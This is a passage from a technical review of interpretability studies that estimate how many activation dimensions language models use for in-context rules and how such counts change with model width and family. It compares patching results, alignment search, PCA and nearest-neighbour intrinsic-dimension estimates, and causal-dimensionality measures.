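By layer 30, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, and Tang and colleagues chose their directions by how well they track the answer's unembedding vector. The patched activation also came from a run on the same query. So patching could have restored accuracy by copying the answer itself rather than a rule that later layers apply.

The dimension counts support this reading. The average vectors for 34 relations differ along at most 33 directions, so a 73-dimensional subspace must include about 40 that don't help separate those averages. The gap is larger in the translation task, where the average vectors for French and Spanish differ along a single direction but the same procedure selected 92 dimensions. Most of those dimensions presumably distinguish individual words.

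The layers at which the interventions began to work support the same conclusion. When the researchers swapped relations at every layer, replacing the whole vector began to work in the middle layers, but replacing the fitted subspace worked only in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model first holds the task information in a diffuse form and then compresses it. Another explanation is that the middle layers already contain information about the rule, but a subspace fitted to answers cannot transfer it until the layers where the answers appear.

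Two of the results seem to suggest that the subspace encodes a rule, but directions that encode answers would produce both. When the same examples were written in three formats, their activations agreed more closely inside the subspace (cosine similarity 0.98) than outside it (0.79). The subspace also grouped activations by relation rather than by format. Encoding answers would have the same effects because rewording a prompt does not change its answer, and the answers to one relation tend to resemble each other, as all capitals are cities. Subspaces fitted to other relations failed, but that does not settle the matter either, because those subspaces would also represent other answers.

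Hendel's dummy query would separate the two explanations. The test would patch the subspace from a prompt with "Peru → Lima" examples and the query "Kenya" into a run where the query is "Norway". The model should then output "Oslo" if the subspace carries the rule, or "Nairobi" if the patch copies the answer. Until someone runs this test at layer 30, the figure of 73 is best understood as the number of directions that carry the combined effect of the rule and the query.

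### A subspace of 1,180 dimensions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found a much larger subspace in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt pairs descriptions with words, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", and the model has to name the object that a new description refers to. The objects came from a set of 1,854 everyday concepts.

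The rule was the same for every query, so centring the activations removed it, and the subspace describes how the activations differ between concepts. To find the subspace, Xu and colleagues looked for components that take nearly the same value for a given concept in every layer from 38 to 79. They then shuffled the concepts separately within each layer, 500 times, and kept each component that was more consistent across layers than its counterpart in 95% of the shuffles. They kept a median of 1,180 components over five runs.

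The patching experiments corrupted part of a prompt with 24 examples, then copied the subspace from the intact prompt into the corrupted one. This restored up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, up to 88% when the example words were corrupted, and up to 98% when the query was corrupted. The best layers were around 40 to 42 in all three cases. The subspace therefore carries information from the examples and nearly all the information the model needs about the query.

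Deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts the probability to roughly a third or less. The model retained some ability to answer, so the remaining dimensions can partly compensate. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly normal in all but the last layers.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the tests with 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. Patching more dimensions always restored more of the log-probability, and 2,048 restored more than 1,180 did. The directions beyond 1,180 were less consistent between layers and between prompts with different examples, but they still affected the output. The figure of 1,180 therefore marks where consistency across layers drops, and is a poor guide to how many dimensions influence the answer.

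A random subspace of the same size did much worse in the 70B model. This control becomes weaker as the subspace fills more of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-3B, the selection rule gave 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces often worked as well or better. This is unsurprising because a random subspace with three-quarters of the dimensions contains, on average, three-quarters of the squared length of any difference between two activations.

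### Why 6, 73 and 1,180 need not conflict

The three groups varied different things, looked at different sites and chose the size of the subspace by different rules.

| | Add k | 34 relations | Reverse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 6 per head | 73 | 1,180 |
| Model | Llama-3-8B-instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
| Site | Three attention heads, layers 13 and 15 | Residual stream, layer 30 | Residual stream, layers 38–79 |
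| What varies | The addend (30 values) | The relation and the answer | The concept (up to 1,854) |
| How the size was chosen | Variance of the average vectors | Covariance with the answers | Consistency across layers |
| Effect of the subspace | 76% accuracy, against 79% with the heads' full vectors | 78.8% of the accuracy gap | 88–98% of the log-probability gap |

The number of dimensions probably depends most on what varies. A few waves are enough to describe thirty addends, because the addends have a simple order and a repeating digit. Everyday objects differ in many more ways, so they probably need more dimensions.

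The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on where in the network it measures. Hu and colleagues studied heads in Llama-3-8B, which have only 128 output dimensions each, and averaged over queries, which removed most of what varies with the input. The residual stream late in the network contains the rule, the query and the developing answer together, so a study there will find more dimensions unless it separates them.

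The number of dimensions also depends on how much of the effect the subspace must reproduce, and the studies measured the effect on different scales. Accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one, while log-probability changes with every small shift. When the effect keeps growing with the number of dimensions, as in Llama-3.1 70B, requiring half of it gives a much smaller subspace than requiring 95%. None of the three groups searched for the smallest subspace that achieves a fixed share of the effect, so none of these numbers is strictly an intervention dimension, and the difference between 73 and 1,180 is not evidence that larger models need more dimensions for a rule.

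### Alignment search on arithmetic and correctness

Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output, so it should come closer to measuring an intervention dimension. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the search to GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Their results were stable across subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

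The smallest subspaces tested had 64 dimensions, so 64 is only an upper limit. These subspaces also cover all six tokens of the prompt at once, which at a model width of 768 makes 4,608 coordinates. The same variable at a single token might give a different count.

The study is more informative about when the network forms a variable. Up to layer 4, the search could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it could find only their total. Between those layers, the best intermediate variable was the sum of the first two numbers, but swapping it gave the predicted output only part of the time. Pîslar and colleagues propose that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. At layer 7, they assigned some inputs to one hypothesis and some to another, and this combination explained more inputs at accuracies of 90% and above than any single hypothesis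 did. This complicates a dimension count, since a subspace may fall short of the required effect because it is too small or because the variable the researcher has in mind exists only for some inputs. In the second case, adding dimensions will not help.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller estimate in *The Confidence Manifold*. They studied how 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters represent whether an answer is correct. Alignment search found at most five dimensions in which swapping the activations of correct and incorrect answers flipped the prediction. They also fitted subspaces of increasing size to the correctness labels and trained a probe inside each. The probes performed best with 2 to 8 dimensions and worse with more. In GPT-2, the chance that the probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32,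 because the probe overfitted to variation in the extra dimensions that was unrelated to correctness.

A single direction, the difference between the two averages, scored 0.72 to 0.91 without a fitted subspace, and adding the subspace raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.08. Alpaca's price comparison was also a yes-or-no variable, yet the same family of search methods found 200 to 400 dimensions for it. The two searches used different models and tasks, but a gap this large suggests that their results depend heavily on how the search handles unnecessary directions.

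### When a patch creates its own effect

A subspace can also change the output without being part of the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) describe how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Suppose that the activations in two runs differ by $\Delta$ along a direction $u$, and that later layers ignore $u$. A second direction $e$, at right angles to $u$, would strongly affect the output, but the activations never vary along it. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (u+e)/\sqrt 2$. The patched activation is

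$$h' = h_b + vv^\top(\Delta u) = h_b + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}(u + e).$$

The patch changes the output because it moves the activation along $e$, which never happens in an ordinary run. Patching $u$ alone changes nothing, and neither does patching the whole vector, because the two runs differ only along $u$. Someone who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that the model stores the variable along $v$, and would count one dimension at this site instead of zero.

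In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept can also satisfy it. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first objection is reasonable when a variable is spread over many directions, because later layers may ignore some of them, and a subspace that includes the ignored directions can still identify the variable correctly. But the example shows that a successful patch is not enough evidence by itself.

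Patching a random subspace is a common control, but it does not test for this illusion. A random subspace usually overlaps little with either $u$ or $e$, so patching it has little effect whether or not the learned subspace is an illusion. Comparing the learned subspace with the whole vector is more useful. In the example, patching the subspace changes the output, but patching the whole vector does not. Patching everything except $v$ moves the activation by $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}(u-e)$, which pushes the output in the opposite direction. In Tang's main experiment, the whole vector recovered more than the subspace, and the remaining dimensions had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the remaining dimensions lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%, which could be a sign of an illusory direction. But the whole vector recovered the entire gap in that model, so an illusion could explain at most part of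 the subspace's effect.

How researchers choose the subspace also matters. Principal components of a set of average vectors lie within the span of the vectors' differences, so Hu's six components cannot include a direction along which the averages never vary. These components also reproduce the heads' vectors almost completely. The evidence from ordinary prompts does not depend on any choice of subspace, because it comes from replacing the output of whole heads. Xu chose the subspace for consistency between layers, without reference to the output, so the procedure could not favour a direction for its effect on the output.

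Alignment search is the most exposed to this problem, because it selects for any direction that changes the output as required. Pîslar's results provide a partial check. At layer 11, a search with 256 dimensions could no longer find the separate numbers, so the method does not succeed with every variable at every layer. When Cho and colleagues erased the directions fitted to correctness, detection fell to chance, which shows that the probe depended on those directions but not that the model did. Their steering experiment is more relevant to the model's behaviour, since moving activations along the correctness direction in Qwen2-7B shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.

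## How the dimension of all activations changes with model width

Most patching studies cover only one or two models, so they offer little evidence about the effect of model size. Studies that compare models of several widths usually make a simpler measurement, the dimension of activations across many texts. Researchers run thousands of ordinary sentences or test questions through each model, save the last token's vector from each text, and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. Estimates based on the number of principal components rise almost in proportion to width, while estimates based on nearest-neighbour distances rise far less.

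### Two counts on the same activations

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024). They used seven Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and widths from 128 to 5,120, all trained on the same text collection, the Pile.

Most of the test sentences came from an artificial grammar. Each had 17 words and described a person doing something to an animal and then to another person. The varying words came from 12 categories of 50 words each. In one version, the researchers chose each of these words independently, which gave 12 free choices. In the others, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3 choices but kept each word equally common. They also shuffled the words of every version to destroy the meaning.

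For each version, they drew five samples of 10,000 sentences and recorded the last token's residual stream at every layer. They counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance and estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. They then averaged each measure over layers and fitted a line to it against model width. The table gives the slopes and the change each slope implies between the narrowest and widest models.

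| Text | PCA slope | Implied change | TwoNN slope | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, 12 free choices | 0.46 | 2,300 | 0.0023 | 11 |
| Sentences, 3 free choices | 0.36 | 1,800 | −0.0003 | −1 |
| Shuffled, 12 free choices | 0.62 | 3,100 | 0.0011 | 5 |
| Shuffled, 3 free choices | 0.61 | 3,100 | 0.0009 | 4 |
| Passages from the Pile | 0.81 | 4,100 | 0.0017 | 9 |

The PCA counts rose with width in an almost perfect straight line, with correlations above 0.99 in every case. Lee and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is robust to width. The slopes make it look more constant than it is, because a rise of 9 is tiny compared with a width of 5,120 but substantial for an estimate in the tens. The TwoNN slope was statistically significant on the Pile and on shuffled text but not on intact sentences, where a test with only seven models could easily have missed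 a moderate increase. The data therefore support only the weaker claim that the intrinsic dimension grows far more slowly than width.

A related estimator that uses more nearest neighbours than TwoNN gave nearly identical results. The 160-million-parameter model was the only outlier in the PCA count. In its intermediate layers, shuffled text needed fewer than 50 of the 768 components, because a few directions had enormous variance. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% reduced the problem.

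### Why the two counts separate

Activations in wider models may curve through more linear dimensions without gaining degrees of freedom, just as adding higher-frequency waves to a circle can make it span more linear dimensions while it remains a one-dimensional curve. Lee and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, proposing that a model needs many linear dimensions to represent all the combinations of words it may encounter, while the few choices behind a sentence determine the intrinsic dimension. Shuffling raised the PCA count and lowered the TwoNN estimate, which fits this explanation. The PCA count also closely tracked the compressed file size of the text in most models, but the TwoNN estimate did not. Lee and colleagues therefore associate linear dimension with surface form and intrinsic dimension with meaning.

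TwoNN correctly ranked the versions of the grammar by their number of free choices, but its estimates did not match that number. In trained models of several sizes, the estimates for the versions with 12 and 3 free choices differed by about 25 rather than 9.

A long tail of low-variance directions would produce the same split without any bending. Suppose that unrelated variation with a total variance of $s$ is spread evenly over many directions. It adds about $2s$ to the squared distance between any two points, so the ratio that TwoNN uses changes from $r_2/r_1$ to

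$$\mu' \approx \sqrt{\frac{r_2^2 + 2s}{r_1^2 + 2s}}.$$

This formula does not include the number of directions in the tail. On a surface with 20 degrees of freedom, the median ratio is 1.035. If $2s$ is 5% of $r_1^2$, the ratio falls slightly, which raises the estimate from 20 to 21, whether the tail covers 1,000 directions or 4,000. But the 99% count could differ by thousands between those two cases.

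The paper's appendix has evidence of such a tail. On intact sentences, the participation ratio was lower than the TwoNN estimate, and a number of components equal to the participation ratio explained 60–80% of the variance. So at most a few dozen directions held most of the variance, and the other directions needed to reach 99% each held little.

Lee and colleagues did not interpret the participation ratio, because they considered it impossible for a linear dimension to be lower than the intrinsic dimension. That is true of the smallest subspace that contains the data, but the participation ratio can be lower when a few directions account for most of the variance. The participation ratio could help distinguish the two explanations, because if it stays nearly constant as width increases, most of the growth in the 99% count must be in the tail. Lee and colleagues plotted it against width but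 did not report a regression.

### Peaks, decisions and embeddings

An average over layers can hide changes in individual layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the dimension of each layer's activations separately, on 20-token passages of ordinary text. They used GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, to reduce the influence of noise. In five models of width 4,096, the estimated dimension was in the tens. It rose to a peak and then fell, and in most models the peak was in the earlier or middle layers.

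Cheng and colleagues then compared three Pythia models, with widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120. The peak was higher in larger models, but it grew proportionally less than width, and most of the growth was between the two smaller models. They relate this to a 2023 finding by three of them, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, that intrinsic dimension levels off as width increases. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because they used the 32nd and 64th neighbours for the smallest model and the 16th and 32nd for the largest. This probably matters little, since halving or doubling the neighbour distance only weakly affected the estimates for the five main models.

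The effect of width is harder to separate from the effect of what the model has learned. Within a single Pythia model, the estimate grew during training while the width stayed the same, and untrained models had no peak. Peak height also differed among the five models of equal width, with Pythia and OPT the highest. Models that predicted text better tended to have higher peaks, but the correlation was weak ($-0.46$ between prediction error and peak height, $p = 0.09$). The growth from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters could therefore reflect better learning as much as a wider residual stream.

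Size may also have opposite effects in different layers. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at the final token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the letter of its answer. This dimension again rose and then fell across the layers, most clearly in the output of the MLPs. Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier and to have a lower dimension in the last layers, and the Llama and Pythia families followed different patterns. If the peak dimension grows with model size while the dimension in the final layers shrinks, the two changes will partly cancel in an average over layers such as Lee's.

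Adding worked examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper, so the number of examples can also affect the estimate. But the task in every prompt was to choose an option, and most of the variation came from the questions and answers.

The embedding table, which supplies the residual stream's starting vectors, shows a different pattern. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) estimated the table's intrinsic dimension in nine Pythia models from each token's five nearest neighbours. The embedding vectors are weights, so they do not depend on a prompt.

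| Parameters | Width | Intrinsic dimension of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 128 | 35 |
| 70M | 512 | 30 |
| 160M | 768 | 27 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 37 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 |

Kataiwa and colleagues emphasize that the share of the width not needed for the intrinsic dimension settles at about 98% from 410 million parameters onwards. The share is 97.6% at both 410 million and 12 billion parameters because the width and the intrinsic dimension each grew about fivefold between those sizes. But the intrinsic dimension hardly changed as the width grew fivefold from 512 to 2,560, and nearly all of its growth came in the two largest models.

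The cause of this jump is unknown. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply early in training, so the embeddings of the largest models may have stayed closer to their random starting values. Kataiwa and colleagues did not follow the largest models through training. Their estimator gave a dimension of only 130 for 100,000 random points in 300 dimensions, so the higher values in the table may be underestimates.

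### What nearest-neighbour estimates can establish

This underestimation is a general problem. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested TwoNN and a related estimator on surfaces of known dimension in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, and found that the error grows drastically as the true dimension increases. This bias makes the dimensions of models of different sizes look more alike than they are, so TwoNN estimates that barely change with model size are limited evidence that the true dimension is constant.

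Schulte and Rügamer also argue that these estimates do not follow the true intrinsic dimension even in relative terms. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which means there is a fixed limit on how much they can stretch the distance between two inputs. Such maps cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network. The argument is weaker for language models because researchers usually measure only the last token's vector. A layer computes that vector from all earlier positions, so it can pick up variation that was at other positions in the previous layer. The dimension of the last token's vectors can therefore rise even though the dimension of all positions taken together cannot.

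Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a finite vocabulary and prompt length allow only finitely many activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Lee and colleagues accept that the points do not come from a continuous surface, but treat the estimate as the dimension such a surface would have if the points had been sampled from it. Under this interpretation, a TwoNN or GRIDE value describes how the points are spaced at a particular distance scale.

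Schulte and Rügamer found that GRIDE estimates rose and fell across layers in much the same way as the entropy of the PCA spectrum in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. This complicates the contrast between linear and nonlinear dimension, because the entropy also comes from PCA. However, it gives much less weight to the low-variance tail than a count of the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. If GRIDE and the entropy also change similarly with width, the important difference between the measures in Lee's experiment may be how strongly they respond to the tail. None of these studies reports testing this.

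### Neighbours that end in the same word

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the choice of texts can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. They measured the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B's activations on 10,000 passages ending in nouns and 10,000 ending in prepositions. The noun passages had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they ended in more than 2,600 different nouns, while the others ended in only about 43 different prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the preposition passages had the higher dimension.

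The reversal depends on which neighbours the estimator uses. Passages that end in the same word usually have similar vectors at that word, so they form a cluster. Suppose that $N$ passages end in $n$ different words, with $m = N/n$ passages for each. GRIDE compares the distance to the $k$th nearest neighbour with the distance to the neighbour halfway there, the $(k/2)$th. There are three cases:

- If $k < m$, both neighbours can end in the same word as the original passage. The estimate then describes how one word's vector varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
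- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must end in other words, at least when the clusters are clearly separated. The estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to one another, the global regime.
- In between, the nearer neighbour can come from the same cluster but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes the two.

The change begins when $k = m$, or equivalently at

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

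different words. With 10,000 passages and the 128th neighbour, this is about 78 words. The prepositions in the first comparison were mostly on one side of this point and the nouns on the other.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with 11 sets of passages, ranging from a single noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 different nouns. Dimension estimates were higher for sets with fewer nouns in the local regime, but rose with the number of nouns in the global regime, up to a plateau. The switch between these patterns came at the predicted point in eight models, including Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Clustering by word was almost complete in the early and middle layers. By the final layers, in the most varied sets, as few as 20–40% of the neighbours that could have shared the same word did.

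The transition depends on the texts and the choice of $k$, not on width, which makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. Pythia models given the same passages and the same $k$ should all be in the same regime, at least outside the last layers. Model families that split text into different tokens are harder to compare, because the same passage may end in a different token. Choosing $k$ separately for each model can also move one of them into another regime.

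Studies that use different texts may measure different quantities. Lee's intact sentences end in one of 50 words, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 200 sentences for each. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, which probably end in the same word, so its nearly constant estimate across widths may describe how a word's vector varies with context. Cheng and colleagues used natural text and looked as far as the 64th neighbour, which brings in sentences with different last words unless the last word is very common. In larger models, the variation within a word could stay nearly constant while the arrangement of words becomes more complex. Both results would then be correct, but Osman and colleagues did not report how the estimate changes with width within each regime.

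### From all activations to one rule

Activations on ordinary text vary mostly with words, topics and positions, and very little with rules. Between widths of 1,024 and 4,096, the slope for Lee's sentences implies about 1,400 additional components, yet a family of addition rules could take up six dimensions in both models. The 99% count might even leave out those six if the differences between rules account for less than 1% of the total variance.

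Shai and colleagues showed in a width sweep that greater width does not by itself raise the PCA count. Pretrained models may use the extra dimensions of a wider residual stream because ordinary text gives them far more to represent, but the number of dimensions used for any particular rule need not change.

A low intrinsic dimension does not limit the linear dimension of a rule family either, since a curved surface can span many linear dimensions.

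Replacing the ordinary text with prompts that contain rules would not be enough either. If every prompt ends in the same arrow, the activations no longer cluster by final word, but they may cluster by rule. Suppose a researcher collects 100 prompts for each of 30 addition rules, and the prompts for each rule form a separate cluster. TwoNN would then compare prompts with the same rule and estimate how many dimensions the queries use. By the same argument as for words, GRIDE would compare only prompts with different rules once $k$ reached 200. A larger model that separated the rules more cleanly could change the estimate at intermediate values of $k$ without using more dimensions for the rules. Averaging the activations over the queries for each rule avoids this problem, as long as the researcher uses the same rules and queries at every width.

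## How the dimension of task-related subspaces changes with size and model family

Testing whether larger models use more dimensions for a task requires giving the same prompts to models of many sizes and counting dimensions the same way each time. Few studies have done this. The broadest comparison covers 18 models and found that the number of dimensions did not grow with model width, but it counted dimensions along which activations differ between prompts rather than between rules. Some other properties of the activations do change with size, though most are not dimension counts.

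### Eighteen models on the same prompts

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured 18 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Eight are base models, trained only to continue text, and ten were trained further to follow instructions. The models have 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Mixtral and the two GPT-OSS models are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their MLPs.

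Guda splits the residual stream vector at a prompt's final token into four orthogonal parts,

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F,$$

in four steps:

1. Take the unembedding vector of the token that the model goes on to predict, scaled to length 1, and call it $\hat u$. The first part is the component along it, $h_P = \hat u\hat u^\top h$.
2. Subtract $h_P$ from every prompt's vector and run PCA on the results. The participation ratio, rounded to a whole number, sets how many components to keep. These components span the subspace D.
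3. Subtract the part in D as well and repeat the procedure on what is left, which gives the subspace S.
4. Everything that remains is F, which Guda calls the complement.

The sizes of D and S therefore depend on the data. If step 2 produced the eigenvalues from the earlier example (50, 30, 10, 5 and five of 1), the participation ratio would be 2.8, so D would have three dimensions. The other six eigenvalues have a participation ratio of 3.3, so S would also have three.

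The main prompt set contains 224 short prompts with one-token answers such as "Yes" or "B". They consist of 14 questions about arithmetic, logic, facts and language, each in 16 versions. Four features of the prompt each take two forms: the wording of the question, the wording of the limit on possible answers, whether irrelevant text comes first, and whether an output format is specified. A second set has 96 story openings for the model to continue. The table gives participation ratios for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over five depths in each network.

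| Model | Width | D, questions | S, questions | F, questions | D, story openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
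| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 | 12.8 |

On the questions, D averaged 3.97 dimensions in these ten models and 4.87 in the base models. S averaged 10.5 in the instruction-tuned models. Neither D nor S correlated significantly with width ($r = 0.27$ for D and $-0.28$ for S). Guda concludes that the region near the prediction stays narrow in wider models and that their extra dimensions go into the complement.

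There is good evidence that D does not grow in proportion to model width. A straight line fitted to the ten values of D rises by about 0.6 dimensions between the narrowest and the widest model (95% confidence interval about −1 to +2), whereas proportional growth would have added about 7. The data don't rule out a rise of one or two dimensions. The trend is upward only if the two GPT-OSS models are included, and the correlation without them is −0.33.

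The complement F contains every direction outside P, D and S, so it must gain coordinates as the model gets wider. Its measured participation ratio, however, did not grow with width. It was 36.0 and 42.5 in the two widest models and 48.2 and 64.7 in the two narrowest. But 224 prompts can differ along at most 223 directions, so this experiment could not have detected an increase of thousands of low-variance dimensions like the one Lee and colleagues found across the Pythia models.

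### How much the prompts determine

The low counts may be due as much to Guda's prompts as to the models. If each of the four format choices shifted the activation by the same vector for every question, those choices would add at most four dimensions. The differences between the 14 questions add at most 13, so the total would be at most 17 for a model of any width.

The story openings, which are more varied, gave higher counts in every model, with an average of 13.6 for D. The participation ratio is therefore sensitive enough to show a difference of this size, so the absence of a rise with width is more informative. Guda interprets the increase as evidence that the demands of the prompts, rather than the model's capacity, determine the dimension.

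None of these subspaces is a task subspace in the sense used here, because the questions differ in wording and often in answer as well as in task. Averaging over many queries for the same rule would have removed most of those differences, but Guda did not do this. Guda intended D to capture the wording and S to capture the identity of the question, but in the instruction-tuned models D separated the questions clearly and hardly changed when they were paraphrased.

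Removing the predicted token's direction probably barely changes the count. On the questions, that direction was on average 84 degrees from the main axes of variation, so only about 1% of its squared length lies along them. D is therefore probably close to the leading principal components of the final-token activations, and its dimension close to the activations' ordinary participation ratio.

Guda also tested whether the subspaces affect the output. Randomly rotating D's contents once, at an early layer, changed the next-token distribution by 0.052 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while scrambling F changed it by 2.8 nats. In the models without experts, D had returned to within two degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer, so later layers must have rebuilt its contents from information held outside D.

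Scrambling D at every step of a longer continuation had a clearer effect. The text diverged immediately, and the model often switched to a different kind of task. Scrambling S changed the text only several tokens later and did not change the kind of task. D therefore influences which task the model performs. But Guda did not copy D from one task into another, so the results don't show how many dimensions are enough to transfer a task.

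These interventions also used subspaces capped at 12 dimensions for D and 16 for S, whereas the published dimension counts are uncapped. On the story openings, six of the ten models had an average count above 12, so in those models the scrambling probably disturbed only part of D.

The study is a preprint by one author, who also wrote the prompts. It is good evidence that the number of main directions of variation does not grow as models get wider, when the prompts stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about rules, because the rule was never the only thing that varied.

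### Family differences and the prompts that reveal them

On the story openings, model family mattered more than size. Gemma had the lowest counts, followed by Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT-OSS and Mixtral. The highest count was four times the lowest, but counts within a family differed by at most a factor of 1.6, and the smaller model had the higher count in that case. The two GPT-OSS models have the same width and had nearly identical counts, although one has six times as many parameters as the other.

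These differences make the effect of width harder to measure. Only three pairs of instruction-tuned models share a family but differ in width, and the largest difference is twofold, between Llama 8B and 70B. Wider differences can only be measured by comparing models from different families. For the story openings, a line fitted to all ten models gives a 95% interval of about −15 to +7 for the change in the number of dimensions from the narrowest model to the widest. This interval again excludes growth in proportion to width, but it includes an increase of about half.

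The ranking of model families by number of dimensions changes with the prompts. GPT-OSS had the lowest counts on the questions (2.3 and 3.2) but almost the highest on the story openings, so it doesn't consistently use more or fewer dimensions than Gemma across the two. Tang and colleagues found larger relation subspaces in Llama than in Qwen, the opposite of the order on Guda's story openings.

Guda suggests that sending tokens to different experts sustains more variation in the residual stream, which would explain the high counts of the mixture-of-experts models. Mistral 7B and Mixtral are the most directly comparable, because both have a width of 4,096. Mixtral's count was 8 higher, but its standard deviation across the five depths was 12, so the comparison is weak evidence. A few directions of very high variance could also lower the participation ratio in some families. Publishing the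 spectra would help distinguish these explanations.

The small number of prompts probably makes the families look more alike than they are. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, a participation ratio of 23.4 measured from 96 prompts corresponds to a true value of about 31, while a measured ratio of 5.9 corresponds to about 6.3.

### Counting the directions that change the output

Guda's counts depend on how much the activations vary. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a count that depends on how much each direction affects the output. Let $J_L(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the scores of all vocabulary tokens before the softmax) with respect to the residual stream at layer $L$, for text $x$. A small step $v$ in the residual stream changes the logits by about $J_L(x)v$. Averaging over many texts gives

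$$\Sigma_L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_L(x)^\top J_L(x)\big].$$

The number $v^\top\Sigma_L v$ is the average squared change in the logits. The causal dimensionality, $\kappa$, is the entropy rank of $\Sigma_L$, so it cannot exceed the width.

Computing $\Sigma_L$ exactly would take too much compute, because each text needs one backward pass per coordinate of the residual stream. Sarkar and Deka instead used sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary directions are called features. They tried seven dictionary sizes at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. For each size, they counted the features that fire often enough to pass a low cutoff and the features that affect the output. They estimated each feature's effect from its activation and a gradient, which takes much less compute than patching every feature separately.

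A larger dictionary can always divide the activations into finer features, but if only $\kappa$ directions affect the output, the number of causally active features should level off. As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of features that fire rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causally active features rose only 4.35-fold.

| Dictionary size | Causally active features |
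|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

To estimate where the count would level off, Sarkar and Deka fitted the curve

$$N(m) = \kappa\,\big(1 - e^{-m/\tau}\big)$$

to the four largest dictionaries, where $m$ is the dictionary size and $\tau$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The fit gave $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, or 0.86 of the width. They left out the smaller dictionaries because of the dip at 65,536, which they attribute to single features splitting into several weaker ones.

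Four points are very few for fitting a curve with two free parameters. The 95% bootstrap interval for the estimate of 1,990 runs from 545, a quarter of the width, to 5,130, which is above the maximum possible. The last doubling of the dictionary raised the measured count by 87%, so the counts show little sign of levelling off, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the last measurement.

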